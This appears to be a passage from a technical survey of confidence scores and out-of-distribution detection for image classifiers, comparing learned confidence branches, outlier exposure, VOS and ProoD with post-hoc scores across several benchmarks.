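| Hint loss | classification loss, with hints at a price | yes | OOD inputs |
| ConfidNet | probability of the true class | no | errors on familiar data |
| SelectiveNet | classification loss and a coverage target | yes | errors on familiar data |
| Deep Gamblers | classification loss with a reserve | yes | errors on familiar data |
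| Generalized ODIN | class labels, through the divided scores | yes | OOD inputs |
| Rotation head | the rotation applied to the image | yes | OOD inputs |

The hint loss is the only method in the table that learns from the classifier's mistakes but was meant for OOD detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained networks with the hint loss, ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers. They found that the learned scores were among the best for detecting errors on familiar images, but other kinds of score were best on OOD images.

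### New targets for trained networks

Recent work often keeps ConfidNet's design of a small head on a frozen network. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) gives a reason for using the features instead of the logits. Some changes in the features leave every logit the same, so no score computed from the logits can detect them. With 512 features and ten classes, at least 502 of the 512 independent directions have no effect on the logits. A head on the features can use this information, but training it on errors on familiar inputs encourages this only where those errors depend on the information. The paper's detector uses the features without training a head.

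Some work that builds on DeVries and Taylor also replaces hints with explicit targets. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) describes a confidence head trained jointly with a model of turbine emissions. The head's target is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the prediction error is smaller.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trains a probe to predict failures in a robot model that turns images and instructions into actions, and its tests include unseen tasks. Labelling every step before a failure as a warning worked best, or about as well as the best option, in nearly every setting.

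Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCPα*, changed ConfidNet's target itself. They classify recordings of Indian classical music by raga, the melodic framework of a piece. Their objection is that a right answer can have a lower target than a wrong one. Dividing by the MSP fixes this for right answers but gives near misses a target of almost 1. Their version keeps the target at 1 for every right answer and uses

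$$\frac{p}{\hat{p} + p + \alpha}$$

for a wrong one, where $p$ is the probability of the true class, $\hat{p}$ is the probability of the predicted class and $\alpha$ sets the margin. The target for an error is then always below $1/(2(1+\alpha))$, however many classes there are. Three examples with $\alpha = 0.1$ show the difference:

| Answer | $p$ | $\hat{p}$ | ConfidNet's target | Divided by MSP | With margin |
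|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, but unsure | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, near miss | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Wrong, dog as "cat" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Separate targets do not guarantee separate outputs, since a right and a wrong answer with the same features still get the same value.

The raga classifier made only about one error for every eight right answers, so Singh and colleagues also put about 20 errors in each training batch of 64. This overrepresents errors in training. A group with 10% errors would have about 29% in these batches, and the head's best output for that group would fall from roughly 0.90 to 0.71 if the classifier were certain of every answer. The ranking of such groups would stay the same.

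The balanced batches and the extra weight on some errors raised AUROC more than the new target did. AUROC here is the probability that a right answer scores higher than an error. With ConfidNet's original target, the new training procedure raised it from 85.1% to 97.4%. The new target raised it further, to 99.5%. MSP's AUROC was 83.6%.

Singh and colleagues then applied the same classifier and head to a second collection, which had 11 of the same 12 ragas but different recording conditions. The head's AUROC dropped to 62.6%, well below MSP's 80.6%. The second collection had no new classes, so the change in recordings was enough to make the head's score worse than MSP. Fine-tuning the head on 5% of the labelled examples from the new collection brought its AUROC back up to 98.2%.

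A head trained by plain regression, without the balanced batches, scored 88.6% on the second collection. Singh and colleagues do not say which collection it was trained on. If it was the first, the collapse may be due to the training procedure rather than to learned heads in general.

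## Training a branch with examples of unfamiliar inputs

The losses described so far use only familiar images, so none of them directly sets the confidence value for an unfamiliar input such as an apple. A more direct approach is to add outliers, such as photographs of other things, to the training data and train the branch to distinguish them from the familiar images. However, these outliers may not resemble the unfamiliar inputs that the classifier later receives.

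### What the ideal branch learns

The branch again has a single output with a sigmoid, which gives a value $b$ between 0 and 1. The target is 1 for a familiar image and 0 for an outlier. A familiar image adds $-\log b$ to the loss, and an outlier adds $-\log(1-b)$.

Suppose training uses equal numbers of both. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be the densities of the two sets at an image $x$, which measure how common images like $x$ are in each. The average loss on such images is then proportional to

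$$-p_{\text{in}}\log b - p_{\text{out}}\log(1-b)$$

The slope is zero where $p_{\text{in}}/b = p_{\text{out}}/(1-b)$, which gives

$$b^* = \frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{in}}+p_{\text{out}}} = \frac{r}{r+1}, \qquad r = \frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{out}}}$$

The branch's best output for an input $x$ is the share of familiar images among all the training images that look like $x$. With $m$ outliers for every familiar image, this share is $r/(r+m)$, which rises with $r$, the density of familiar images at $x$ divided by the density of outliers there. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that changing $m$ does not affect the ranking of the inputs, AUROC or FPR95.

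The ratio depends on the outliers as much as on the familiar data. Take the photograph of an apple, and suppose that 0.01% of CIFAR-10 images look much like it, perhaps close-ups of red cars. These invented figures show the effect of two outlier sets:

| Outlier training data | Outliers that look like the apple | Density ratio $r$ | Best $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.0001% | 100 | 0.99 |
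| Varied web photographs | 0.19% | 0.053 | 0.05 |

The first branch accepts the apple and the second flags it, although both have learned their task perfectly. The loss would not determine $b$ for the apple if neither set contained anything like it.

The same loss works for text. *AP-OOD* (2026) replaces the sigmoid with $b = \exp(-d^2)$, where $d$ is a distance that training makes small for familiar texts and large for outliers. According to the paper, outliers that fully represent later inputs are hard to find, so detectors use a large and varied collection instead, such as the web text in C4.

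### Adding outliers to the hint loss

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used outliers to train DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch. They trained networks with the published code, then fine-tuned the branch with an extra loss term, $0.5\log c$ averaged over the outliers, which decreases as $c$ decreases.

The extra term does not lead to a density ratio. If the classifier is certain and right about the familiar images near $x$, their only loss is the penalty $-\lambda\log c$, and the average loss is proportional to

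$$(0.5\,p_{\text{out}} - \lambda\,p_{\text{in}})\log c$$

The best $c$ is then 0 where the bracket is positive and 1 where it is negative, but a real network fine-tuned briefly will give values in between.

The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over test sets that were not used as outliers. The MSP scores come from a classifier trained with DeVries and Taylor's code, so the comparison is closer than the one in 2018.

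| Training data | MSP | Branch | Branch with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.4 | 86.9 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 85.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 65.3 | 63.4 | 90.6 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the branch performed worse than maximum softmax probability (MSP) when trained without outliers, but far better when trained with them. On the two CIFAR datasets, training with outliers also improved AUROC by more than adding the branch alone had.

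### Uniform class probabilities

The main method in the same paper, outlier exposure, needs no branch. It trains the class head to give every class the same probability on outliers. For $K$ classes, an outlier adds

$$-\frac{0.5}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$$

to the loss, while familiar images keep their ordinary loss. With ten classes, the average before the factor of 0.5 is 2.30 for uniform probabilities. If the network gives "cat" 90% and shares the rest equally, it is 4.06. The score is still the MSP.

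Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers in this way for ten epochs. For the CIFAR classifiers, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, with the CIFAR images removed. Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. Both results are higher than those of the branch trained with outliers, but the networks and training code differed.

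The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Using 50,000 of the tiny images worked almost as well as using many more, but using CIFAR-10, which also has 50,000 training images but only ten classes, hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. Adding noise to training images did not produce useful outliers either, because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of OOD input.

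Training with outliers can also help a classifier detect inputs quite different from those outliers. Training a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers raised its AUROC for detecting icons such as emojis from 96.4% to 99.8%.

### Two quantities behind several methods

Bitterwolf and colleagues asked what outlier exposure would estimate with unlimited data and a perfect fit. If $b$ is the ideal branch value and $q_k$ the probability of class $k$ given that the image is familiar, the best class probabilities are

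$$p_k = b\,q_k + \frac{1-b}{K}$$

and the MSP becomes

$$\frac{1}{K} + b\left(\max_k q_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With outlier exposure, the MSP therefore depends on both whether the image is familiar and whether its class is clear. Suppose one image is almost certainly familiar ($b = 0.9$) but equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and another is probably unfamiliar ($b = 0.4$) but looks exactly like a truck. With ten classes, both get an MSP of 0.46, whereas a binary branch gives them 0.9 and 0.4.

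Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that names the country of a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same for all countries, so when a photograph shows that side, the best classifier spreads its probability evenly across them. Because outlier exposure trains the classifier to do the same for a poker chip, the MSP cannot separate the coin from the chip, but a binary branch can.

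Another common design adds a class for outliers to the class head. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), for example, gives a plant-disease classifier a sixth output. It treats the result as a kind of upper bound, because the design assumes that the developer already has labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs. In the ideal case, one minus the probability of the extra class equals $b$, and the largest probability among the known classes equals $b\max_k q_k$. An energy score fine-tuned on outliers also ranks images by $b$.

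To test how much of this holds in practice, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks of the same architecture with each method, using OpenImages, a set of about nine million photographs, as outliers. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent on datasets not used in training. "Combined" means that the formula for outlier exposure uses both the branch and the class probabilities.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
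|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary classifier | 53.0 | 67.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 15.2 | 35.0 |
| Extra class, largest known-class probability | 16.5 | 33.3 |
| Branch, shared features | 19.6 | 31.9 |
| Branch, separate network | 23.5 | 32.5 |
| Combined, shared features | 16.1 | 33.1 |
| Combined, separate networks | 21.4 | 41.9 |

The methods trained on outliers have similar averages, and none is best on both datasets. Sharing features with the classifier helped the branch, especially on CIFAR-10. When Bitterwolf and colleagues combined the shared branch with an ordinary classifier trained without outliers, FPR95 was 16.0% and 33.4%, so nearly all of the gain from sharing came from improving the branch.

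The branch has an advantage when labels are scarce, because it can be trained on familiar images that have no class labels. When only one in ten CIFAR-10 images was labelled, the branch also used the unlabelled images and had an average FPR95 of 28.4%, compared with 86.4% for outlier exposure, which used only the labelled ones.

### Learning the chosen outliers

Despite these averages, the shared branch did badly on new classes. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its FPR95 was 4.7% on house numbers, compared with 47.9% for ordinary MSP. But on CIFAR-100 its FPR95 was 77.5%, worse than MSP's 60.4%.

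The density ratio suggests why. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, while OpenImages consists of larger photographs that Bitterwolf and colleagues shrank to the same size. A branch can learn to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages partly by how the images look, so it may treat a CIFAR-100 image as familiar.

The result depends on which outliers are used in training. The table gives AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. "Product" means the branch value multiplied by the largest class probability, and the last column is for an ordinary classifier trained without outliers.

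| Outlier training data | Branch alone | Product | Outlier exposure | Ordinary MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 55.2 | 88.5 | 88.3 | 87.8 |
| OpenImages | 68.3 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 94.8 | 95.1 | 94.8 | 87.8 |

The branch works well only in the last row, where the test is easier than it seems. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed CIFAR images from the outliers, but other pictures of the CIFAR-100 classes probably remained, so the branch may have been trained on the kinds of object it had to flag. The collection's creators have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images.

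When trained with SVHN house numbers as outliers, the branch separated them from CIFAR-10 perfectly, but its AUROC averaged only 58.5% on seven other kinds of image. On classroom photographs it was 37.3%, well below chance. A separate branch trained against uniform noise also separated the noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly, but averaged 45.9% on everything else. Both training tasks were so easy that the branch could solve them without learning much about the familiar images.

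The product of the branch's score and the classifier's confidence in its predicted class was much less fragile, averaging 90.2% after training on house numbers. It is high only when an image looks familiar and clearly belongs to one class, so the class probabilities can still lower the score of an image that the branch accepts. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the product when it isn't known what inputs the classifier will later receive.

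*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also objects that detectors trained on outliers tend to overfit differences between datasets that have nothing to do with the classes, such as image style. Bitterwolf and colleagues say that even a different resizing method can let a detector separate the datasets perfectly in training but leave it unable to detect others. The faulty resizing in the older test sets could therefore cause similar problems in training.

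Drawing the outliers from the same source as the familiar data removes much of this shortcut, but detection remains hard. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as familiar data and 800 others as outliers. Outlier exposure had an average AUROC of 85.8% and an FPR95 of 69.2% on the test sets. The paper's own variant reduced FPR95 to 63.6% but also lowered AUROC to 80.8%.

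There is also evidence that no single outlier set is enough to identify the right features for every later input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) kept only 32 directions from an ImageNet classifier's features, computed from ImageNet and one set of new classes. The Mahalanobis distance then detected those new classes better but became much worse on textures and wildlife photographs.

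They also trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet features from the features of each OOD dataset, and tested it on held-out images from the same two sets. This classifier amounts to a one-layer branch trained on frozen features with ideal outliers. It still could not clearly separate the harder datasets from ImageNet, because some unfamiliar images had practically the same features as familiar ones. Better outliers cannot fix this unless training also changes the features.

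### Artificial outliers in feature space

Virtual outlier synthesis, or VOS (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), generates outliers from the familiar data during training, so none have to be collected. It generates them as penultimate features, since a vector of a few hundred or thousand numbers is easier to generate than a realistic image.

The method keeps recent feature vectors for each class and computes the class means and a shared covariance matrix, as for the Mahalanobis distance. For each class, it then draws 10,000 random vectors from the class's Gaussian distribution and keeps the least likely one, which lies at the edge of the class. The class head turns this vector into logits, from which the method computes an energy $E$.

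The uncertainty branch receives only this energy. A small network $\phi$ with one hidden layer of 512 units transforms it, and a sigmoid gives the confidence value:

$$b = \frac{1}{1+e^{\phi(E)}}$$

Training uses the binary loss, with target 1 for real features and 0 for artificial ones. The branch's only input is the energy $E$, a single number, so it cannot use any information in the features that $E$ does not capture. If $\phi$ always increases with $E$, the branch ranks inputs exactly as the energy score does. Any improvement must then come from how the loss changes the features and the class head.

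VOS was mainly designed for object detection, where a network finds and names several objects in each image. Du and colleagues trained on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes such as person, car and dog, and tested on COCO photographs without those classes. These are the AUROC figures in percent:

| Outliers used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None, MSP | 83.5 |
| None, energy | 83.7 |
| Real features with added noise | 68.0 |
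| Gaussian noise in feature space | 86.0 |
| VOS | 88.7 |
| Real photographs, with outlier exposure | 90.2 |

VOS performed nearly as well as outlier exposure without using any outside images. Adding noise to real features worked badly, perhaps because many of the resulting vectors were still typical of their class, so the network was trained to reject features it should accept.

On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, VOS had an average FPR95 of 24.9%, compared with 33.0% for energy and 51.1% for MSP. Two of the six test sets were the old resized LSUN and iSUN images. The artificial outliers lie only at the edges of the known classes, so if an apple's features fall in the middle of the "automobile" class, VOS trains the network to accept it.

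### A guarantee against small changes

An attacker can slightly alter an unfamiliar image's pixels to raise its confidence score so that a detector accepts it. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, built a detector called ProoD that limits how much such changes can raise the score. For a given OOD image, they compute an upper limit on the confidence of every image whose pixel values differ from the original by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

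The calculation finds a lower and an upper bound for each unit's output, one layer at a time. Suppose a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.50$ and $x_2 = 0.30$, and each input can change by up to 0.01. The output is 0.70 when the inputs don't change. Its upper bound is $2 \times 0.51 - 0.29 = 0.73$ and its lower bound is $2 \times 0.49 - 0.31 = 0.67$. The next layer starts from these bounds. In deep networks the bounds become too loose to be useful, so Meinke and colleagues use a separate branch with only five layers that works directly on the image.

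They train this branch with the binary loss, but for outliers they use the upper bound on its output instead of the actual output. The branch therefore has to give a low value to every small alteration of an outlier. They then freeze the branch and combine it with a deep classifier using the formula for outlier exposure. With ten classes, the final confidence cannot exceed $0.1 + 0.9\,b_{\max}$, where $b_{\max}$ is the bound on the branch's value. A bound of 0.3 limits the confidence to 0.37, even if an attacker completely fools the classifier.

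The guaranteed AUROC below uses the upper limit of each OOD image's score. All figures are percentages. The last row uses nine groups of animals from ImageNet as the familiar data.

| Familiar and OOD images | Outlier exposure | The same, under attack | ProoD | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 97.3 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 92.3 | 0.0 | 91.5 | 19.7 |
| Animals, flowers | 96.9 | 0.2 | 96.9 | 57.5 |

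Outlier exposure fails completely under attack, while ProoD keeps some ability to separate the images. ProoD's guarantee is still weak in absolute terms, especially on CIFAR-100. Meinke and colleagues report that no current method, including theirs, can give a useful guarantee for FPR95.

The small branch alone is a poor detector, with an AUROC of 72.6% on SVHN, but its guaranteed AUROC there is 65.6%, higher than ProoD's. ProoD loses some of the guarantee because Meinke and colleagues raise the branch's output before training the classifier. On CIFAR-10 they add 3 to it before the sigmoid, which raises the odds that an image is familiar 20-fold and turns a value of 0.05 into 0.51. This makes the combined detector better on unaltered images but loosens the limit on altered ones.

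Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, against 95.01% for an ordinary classifier, and the extra branch uses less than a third as much memory as the classifier. The detector still depends on a suitable outlier set. The guarantee is specific to each image, so if the branch gives an unaltered image of an apple a high value, the guaranteed upper limit for that image is high too.

### Outlier exposure and errors on familiar images

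A binary branch is not trained to detect the classifier's mistakes. A dog image that the classifier labels as a cat is still familiar, so the ideal branch gives it a high value. Score B behaves this way in the ten-image example, whereas the hint loss trains the branch to give misclassified images low values.

Outlier exposure can make errors on familiar images harder to detect, even though its score includes the class probabilities. For an image that resembles no outlier, $b$ is 1 and the ideal MSP is the same as without outliers, but Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *OpenMix* that real networks did worse. They trained three architectures on each CIFAR dataset, with and without 300,000 random images as outliers, and measured how well MSP separated right answers from errors on familiar images. These are the results for WideResNet. AURC is multiplied by 1,000, and FPR95 is the share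 of errors accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of right answers.

| Training | AURC | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 4.76 | 93.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | 4.83 | 93.1% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 46.84 | 88.5% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | 58.05 | 86.4% | 63.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the differences in AURC and AUROC were too small to mean much, but FPR95 was clearly worse. On CIFAR-100, all three measures got worse, and the other two architectures showed the same pattern. Since AUROC does not depend on the number of errors, its fall means the ranking itself got worse.

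Zhu and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered the confidence of correctly classified images, bringing it closer to that of misclassified ones. It also packed the features of each class more tightly relative to the distance between classes. Tighter classes leave more room between them for unfamiliar images, but a misclassified image already lies near or inside the wrong class, where it becomes harder to distinguish from correctly classified ones.

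Zhu and colleagues' own method, OpenMix, replaces the uniform target with an extra class for outliers. This change alone brought little improvement, because ordinary outliers look very different from misclassified familiar images. OpenMix therefore blends each outlier with a familiar image, pixel by pixel, and blends the labels in the same proportion. For example, a blend of 70% dog image and 30% outlier has the target 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for the extra class. This teaches the network to be less certain about images close to the familiar data, where its errors also occur. They report that OpenMix improved error detection and also detected OOD inputs well.

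## Independent comparisons with post-hoc scores

DeVries and Taylor trained their networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, two ten-class datasets. Three later benchmarks by other researchers test the confidence branch on harder data and compare it with many more scores. In two of them, the branch beats maximum softmax probability (MSP) on most CIFAR-10 tests but loses on most other data. The third computes the learned score and the post-hoc scores from the same networks, which helps separate the quality of the score from the quality of the features.

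### OOD detection on four training sets

OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 40 methods. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, three times per method, and averaged the results. For the full ImageNet-1K, they used a ResNet-50 and one run. If a training method had no official ImageNet network, they fine-tuned an ordinary one for 30 epochs. They probably did this for the confidence branch, since DeVries and Taylor did not train on ImageNet.

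To tune the CIFAR classifiers, Zhang and colleagues use 1,000 OOD images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that are not in the test. For the ImageNet classifiers, they use 1,763 OOD photographs held out from OpenImage-O. They also use these images to choose which saved version of a network to test. This may help the confidence branch, because its score can deteriorate late in training when the classifier stops making errors.

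The table gives AUROC in percent, first for near-OOD and then for far-OOD images. ASH, a strong post-hoc method on ImageNet, removes a large share of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest before computing the score.

| Training data | Confidence branch | MSP | A strong post-hoc score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.84 / 92.85 | 88.03 / 90.73 | nearest neighbours: 90.64 / 92.96 |
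| CIFAR-100 | 71.60 / 68.90 | 80.27 / 77.76 | energy: 80.91 / 79.77 |
| ImageNet-200 | 79.10 / 90.43 | 83.34 / 90.13 | ASH: 82.38 / 93.90 |
| ImageNet-1K | 70.66 / 83.94 | 76.02 / 85.23 | ASH: 78.17 / 95.74 |

On CIFAR-10, the branch beat MSP by about two points in both groups, a margin several times the variation between runs. Of the 20 post-hoc scores, only nearest-neighbour distance beat the branch on near-OOD images.

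On CIFAR-100, the branch was almost nine points worse than MSP on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. A random far-OOD image got a higher confidence value than a random CIFAR-100 image 31% of the time, compared with 22% for MSP. On ImageNet-200, the branch matched MSP on far-OOD images but was four points worse on near-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, it was worse than MSP on both, and 15 of the 19 post-hoc scores beat it on near-OOD images.

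Other ways of changing the training did better. These are AUROC figures for the rotation head and outlier exposure on near-OOD images, and for Generalized ODIN and outlier exposure on far-OOD images:

| Training data | Near: branch | Near: rotation head | Near: outlier exposure | Far: branch | Far: Generalized ODIN | Far: outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
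| CIFAR-100 | 71.6 | 76.4 | 88.3 | 68.9 | 85.7 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 92.3 | 89.0 |
| ImageNet-1K | 70.7 | 76.5 | not tested | 83.9 | 85.5 | not tested |

The rotation head beat the branch on near-OOD images in every row, but it scored below MSP on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Generalized ODIN did well mainly on far-OOD detection. On near-OOD images, it was slightly worse than the branch on CIFAR-10 and two points worse on ImageNet-200.

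Outlier exposure had the best near-OOD result in each of the three rows where Zhang and colleagues tested it. They attribute its CIFAR-100 result to the outliers' resemblance to the Tiny ImageNet test images. The outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes, none of which appeared in the test images. The advantage did not extend to images unlike the outliers, and on ImageNet-200 outlier exposure was slightly worse than MSP at far-OOD detection. They did not test it on ImageNet-1K because it is hard to find outliers that do not overlap with the test images.

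Zhang and colleagues conclude that special training methods work best on small datasets and post-hoc scores on large ones. They suggest that the more complicated training may need larger models or more time. But some simple changes to training helped on ImageNet-1K. AugMix, which blends each training image with altered copies of itself, raised near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 77.5% for MSP and from 78.2% to 82.2% for ASH.

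As in 2018, the MSP figures come from separate networks without a branch. The poor result on CIFAR-100 could therefore mean that the branch uses the features badly, that the hint loss makes the features worse, or both.

### Detecting wrong answers from any cause

Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, FD-Shifts, uses AURC to compare twelve scores on convolutional networks by how many wrong answers a system would accept. These include MSP, the maximum logit, and several scores that average 50 predictions with dropout left on. They also include three learned scores that nobody had compared with each other before: DeVries and Taylor's confidence value, ConfidNet's estimate of the true-class probability, and the reserve from Deep Gamblers.

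The tests range from ordinary test images, through corrupted images (for instance, with blur or noise) and unseen kinds of a known class, to new classes. For CIFAR-100, the test of unseen kinds groups the classes into broader ones, such as fish, and leaves one kind out of each group during training.

This table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better. Most figures are averages of five runs.

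| Test | MSP | Confidence branch | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary test images | 5.62 | 5.22 | 5.32 | 5.39 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 93.0 | 97.5 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as OOD | 226 | 226 | 224 | 243 |
| CIFAR-10 with SVHN as OOD | 429 | 420 | 427 | 422 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary test images | 70.2 | 91.3 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen kinds of known classes | 230 | 241 | 232 | 376 |
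| CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD | 312 | 332 | 321 | 325 |
| CIFAR-100 with SVHN as OOD | 533 | 617 | 552 | 520 |

The branch ranked first of the twelve on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, though the runner-up, MSP averaged over dropout, was 0.01 behind. It also ranked first with house numbers as the OOD images. It came last on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100, it came last in five of the six tests and eleventh in the other.

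The AURC figures for new classes look alarming partly because the tests contain so many OOD images. Let $a$ be the share of right answers among all the test images. A perfect score would accept all of these first, so the error rate is 0 up to coverage $a$ and $1 - a/\kappa$ at any higher coverage $\kappa$. Averaging over all coverages gives the lowest possible AURC:

$$\int_a^1\left(1-\frac{a}{\kappa}\right)d\kappa = 1 - a + a\ln a$$

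With SVHN as the OOD data, only about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 classifiers' answers are right, and the minimum, which a perfect ranking would reach, is about 409. The branch came closer to its minimum than MSP did, at 12 above it compared with 20. For the CIFAR-100 classifiers, the branch was about 140 above the minimum, more than twice as far as MSP at about 65.

The branch had a lower AURC than MSP in four of the 23 tests across six training sets, and three of those four were on CIFAR-10. ConfidNet beat MSP in ten tests and Deep Gamblers did so in eleven, so these two were about even with the baseline. Jaeger and colleagues used held-out data to choose separately for each method whether to train with dropout, so the comparison is not strictly between scores on one network.

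A bad reimplementation could also make a method look weak. Jaeger and colleagues checked for this in an appendix that compares their networks with the original results. For the branch, the only substantial change was a different schedule for lowering the learning rate. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with both schedules and found that theirs was worse only with Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data, where AUROC was 96.5% instead of the original 97.0%. They also trained for 250 epochs instead of 200, which did not help.

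This check makes a faulty reimplementation unlikely on CIFAR-10. It is weaker evidence for CIFAR-100, where DeVries and Taylor had no results to reproduce. Their branch beat MSP on CIFAR-100 in the 2018 paper on outlier exposure, so the failure on CIFAR-100 depends on the network, the training or the choice of OOD images. Still, two independent benchmarks found the failure with different networks, VGG-13 and ResNet-18.

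### Tissue slides and wildlife cameras

FD-Shifts also includes data closer to practical use. CAMELYON-17 contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue, which a classifier labels as tumour or normal. Its shifted test images come from a hospital that did not contribute to the training set. iWildCam contains photographs from automatic cameras that record animals. The table again gives AURC multiplied by 1,000.

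| Test | MSP | Confidence branch | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, ordinary test images | 10.1 | 33.8 | 5.04 | 4.08 |
| Tissue, new hospital | 143 | 282 | 132 | 218 |
| Wildlife, ordinary test images | 62.3 | 95.8 | 143 | 101 |
| Wildlife, new species | 217 | 234 | 214 | 246 |

On the tissue task, Deep Gamblers ranked first of the twelve scores on ordinary images, and ConfidNet ranked first on images from the new hospital. The confidence branch, a learned score like those two, ranked last on both. This task has only two classes, so the number of classes cannot fully explain the branch's failures.

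The hint loss also made the tissue classifier less accurate, but this explains only part of the gap. With perfect rankings, the AURC would have been about 5.5 for the branch's networks and 1.8 for the ordinary ones, a much smaller difference than between the actual values of 33.8 and 10.1. The branch also ranked right answers above wrong ones 83.7% of the time, compared with 89.2% for MSP.

ConfidNet's success on tissue images does not make it a safe choice for applied work, because it did much worse than MSP on ordinary wildlife photographs. Its AURC there was more than twice that of MSP, and its AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors was 70.8%, against 89.1% for MSP.

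Changing the classifier often made a larger difference than changing the score. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, the AURC of plain MSP fell from 10.1 to 0.09 on ordinary tissue images, from 143 to 62.5 on images from the new hospital, and from 70.2 to 14.2 on CIFAR-100. But the transformer was worse on ordinary wildlife photographs, where AURC rose from 62.3 to 86.1. Jaeger and colleagues did not test any of the three learned scores on the transformer.

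Other medical benchmarks also give no general reason to prefer specialized scores over MSP. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one benchmark where no score beat MSP across all sources of failure, and another, OpenMIBOOD, where feature-based scores did best.

### Post-hoc scores on the same networks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier released their benchmark in November 2025 and have since revised it. They trained VGG-13 classifiers with the hint loss, the Deep Gamblers loss, and the ordinary loss with an added ConfidNet head. On each network they computed the learned confidence value and 21 other scores. All the scores on a given network use the same features, so the confidence value would still do well in this comparison if the hint loss had damaged those features, provided the branch made the best use of what remained.

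Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet as the familiar data. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the familiar data, which they measured with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. They tuned all the scores on familiar images alone, so the post-hoc scores had no advantage from being tuned on OOD data.

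They do not name a single winner in each setting. A statistical test compares the ranks of the scores, and the result is a group that the test cannot distinguish from the best one. These are the scores that appeared most persistently in the winning groups for VGG-13:

| Test | Leading scores |
|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | generalised entropy, MSP, learned confidence values |
| Near-OOD | energy, maximum logit |
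| Mid-OOD | cosine score, boundary distance, energy |
| Far-OOD | cosine score, boundary distance, neighbour guidance |

The cosine score is the largest cosine of the angle between the penultimate features $z$ and a class's weight vector $w_k$ in the class head:

$$\max_k \frac{w_k^\top z}{\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert}$$

It depends only on the direction of the features, not their size. Boundary distance measures how far the features are from the point where the classifier would change its answer. Neighbour guidance uses similarity to stored training features.

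The learned confidence values are among the best scores only for detecting errors on familiar images. The broad pattern was the same for all three training methods. So a network trained with the hint loss can contain useful information about unfamiliar images that its confidence branch does not use well, and a score computed from the logits or features can recover some of it.

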